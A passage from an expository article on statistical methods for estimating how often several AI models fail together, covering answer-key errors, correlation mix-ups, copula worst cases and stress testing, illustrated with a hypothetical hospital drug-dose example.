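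Reading only the recorded failures biases the count of joint failures, because the review can only lower it. If the answer key contains the same mistake that the models make, the test records a joint failure as a joint success. Reviewers should therefore also read a random sample of the questions that every model apparently got right.

Showing a lower rate of joint failure requires a more accurate answer key. If one in a thousand of the key's answers is wrong, a test of 30,000 questions will record about 30 false joint failures. The tester would have to find and correct nearly all of them to show a rate below one in 10,000.

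### Using ρ where the model needs r

Chen found another error in the same study before publishing. The failure correlation ρ, which averaged 0.53 in the June data, had been used in place of the latent correlation r, which averaged about 0.78. This gave a predicted all-wrong rate of 0.16%, so the reported 5.2% seemed to be 32 times the Gaussian model's prediction. Using r raised the prediction to 2.1%, which reduced the gap to 2.5-fold, and the audit then removed the remaining gap.

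The effect is large even with clean data. In the earlier example of ten systems with p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, an analyst who used 0.3 as the latent correlation would put the chance of joint failure at 0.012% instead of 0.31%, more than 25 times too low. The analyst could catch the mistake by comparing the model's predicted number of double failures for two systems with the actual number, which a correctly fitted model has to match.

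After the correction, Chen's results no longer conflict with those of Turkmen and colleagues, who report that a simulated Gaussian copula captured how real models err on medical questions, MMLU and film reviews. They tested about a dozen models, each of which failed fairly often. The good fit is reassuring for voting on similar questions, but it is weak evidence about failures a hundred times rarer, because copulas that agree on ordinary errors can give very different estimates for rare ones.

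### Worst cases when the dependence is unknown

When joint failures are too rare to count, an analyst can still estimate how likely they could be at most. If the analyst knows only how often each system fails, the worst case is that all the systems fail whenever the most reliable one does, so the others add no protection. Knowing ρ narrows the range of possible probabilities, especially if shared conditions are the only link between the systems.

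Detailed knowledge of how the systems behave together may not narrow the estimated chance of joint failure any further when the events are very rare, as De Vecchi, Nendel and Vanduffel (2026) prove in *Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk*. They consider several financial losses whose individual distributions are known, and a reference model, such as a Gaussian copula, of how the losses depend on one another. They call the dependence hidden if the reference copula is right except during one rare event, when every loss takes its largest values at the same time. The copula gives no information about how the losses are linked during that event.

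A very rare joint failure changes the joint distribution only slightly, but a bank's capital requirement depends on such rare events. De Vecchi and colleagues show that even if the true distribution must stay close to the reference model, the worst case far enough into the tail is the same as if nothing were known about the dependence. In their credit example, the default probabilities are known and only small departures from a Gaussian copula are allowed, yet the bank may still have to prepare to lose everything it has lent.

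A similar change could go unnoticed in a set of AI systems. Suppose five systems each fail once in 1,000 occasions and seem to be independent, so we would expect them all to fail together once in a quadrillion occasions. If a tenth of each system's failures came from one shared condition that makes all five fail, each system would be as reliable as before, but all five would fail together once in 10,000 occasions. A test of 10,000 cases would miss the condition 37% of the time.

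De Vecchi and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may find such extreme dependence unrealistic, but reply that extreme joint movements do occur and that an analyst without enough data on the tail should allow for a wide range of possibilities. This is a good reason not to treat a fitted copula as proof of safety. But the worst case shows what is possible rather than what is likely, and an operator who always assumed it would have no reason to buy a second system.

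Counting joint failures directly is the best way to guard against hidden dependence between systems. If 30,000 independent trials from the right population produce no joint failures, the joint failure rate is probably below one in 10,000, however the systems' failures are related. This result depends on how the trials were sampled and marked, but it doesn't require a copula to model the dependence.

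### Testing under hard conditions

A tester who suspects that joint failures happen mostly under stress can learn more by testing stressed cases. In the earlier example with calm and stressed regimes, 100 ordinary cases have a 3% chance of including a joint failure of all five systems, while 100 stressed cases have a 96% chance.

The tester may choose the wrong conditions. Salako and Zhao note that software may pass tests meant to be difficult because the tests were not difficult for that software. The tester can quickly check for this by measuring each system's individual failure rate. If the supposedly hard cases don't raise these rates, a lack of joint failures on those cases is little evidence of how the systems behave under stress. The tester also needs to keep results from hard cases separate from results from ordinary ones, because mixing them in arbitrary proportions changes p, ρ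 and the all-wrong rate.

To calculate an overall rate from the test results, the analyst multiplies the joint failure rate in each kind of condition by how often that condition occurs, then adds the products. These frequencies, called scenario weights, can come from records for routine conditions, but are largely a matter of judgement for a war, a new kind of cyberattack or a change in the law. Readers can evaluate that judgement only if the analyst states it.

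### What a claim of diversity should report

Readers can check a claim that several models are "diverse" or "largely independent" only if it comes with six pieces of information. The table shows them for a hypothetical hospital that uses three models to check drug doses.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Failure event | The model's dose differs by more than 20% from the one two pharmacists agreed on |
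| Population | 30,000 prescriptions drawn at random from the hospital's past year |
| Each model's failure probability (p) | 2.1%, 2.4% and 3.0% |
| Joint counts | 60, 70 and 80 for the three pairs; 7 for all three, after reviewers removed 5 caused by errors in the pharmacists' doses |
| Dependence model | None, because the rate comes from the count |
| Stress assumption | A drug shortage, which did not occur that year, will affect 1% of prescriptions; all three models failed on 3 of 100 simulated cases |

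This implies that all three models fail together on 0.023% of ordinary prescriptions (exact interval 0.009% to 0.048%). Independent models would do so on 0.0015%, about a fifteenth as often. If the hospital had reported only the average failure correlation of about 0.07, the models would have looked almost independent.

The estimate also depends heavily on the assumptions about the shortage. Including the shortage raises the estimated rate of joint failure from 0.023% to 0.053%, so more than half of the total comes from a condition the hospital has only simulated. If the shortage affects 0.1% of prescriptions instead of 1%, the total is 0.026%. If it affects 5%, the total is 0.17%. The failure rate during a shortage is also uncertain, since three failures in 100 simulated cases are consistent with a rate anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. Testing another 30,000 ordinary prescriptions would do little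 to narrow this range. A few hundred more simulated shortage cases would narrow it considerably, but they would not show how often shortages will occur.
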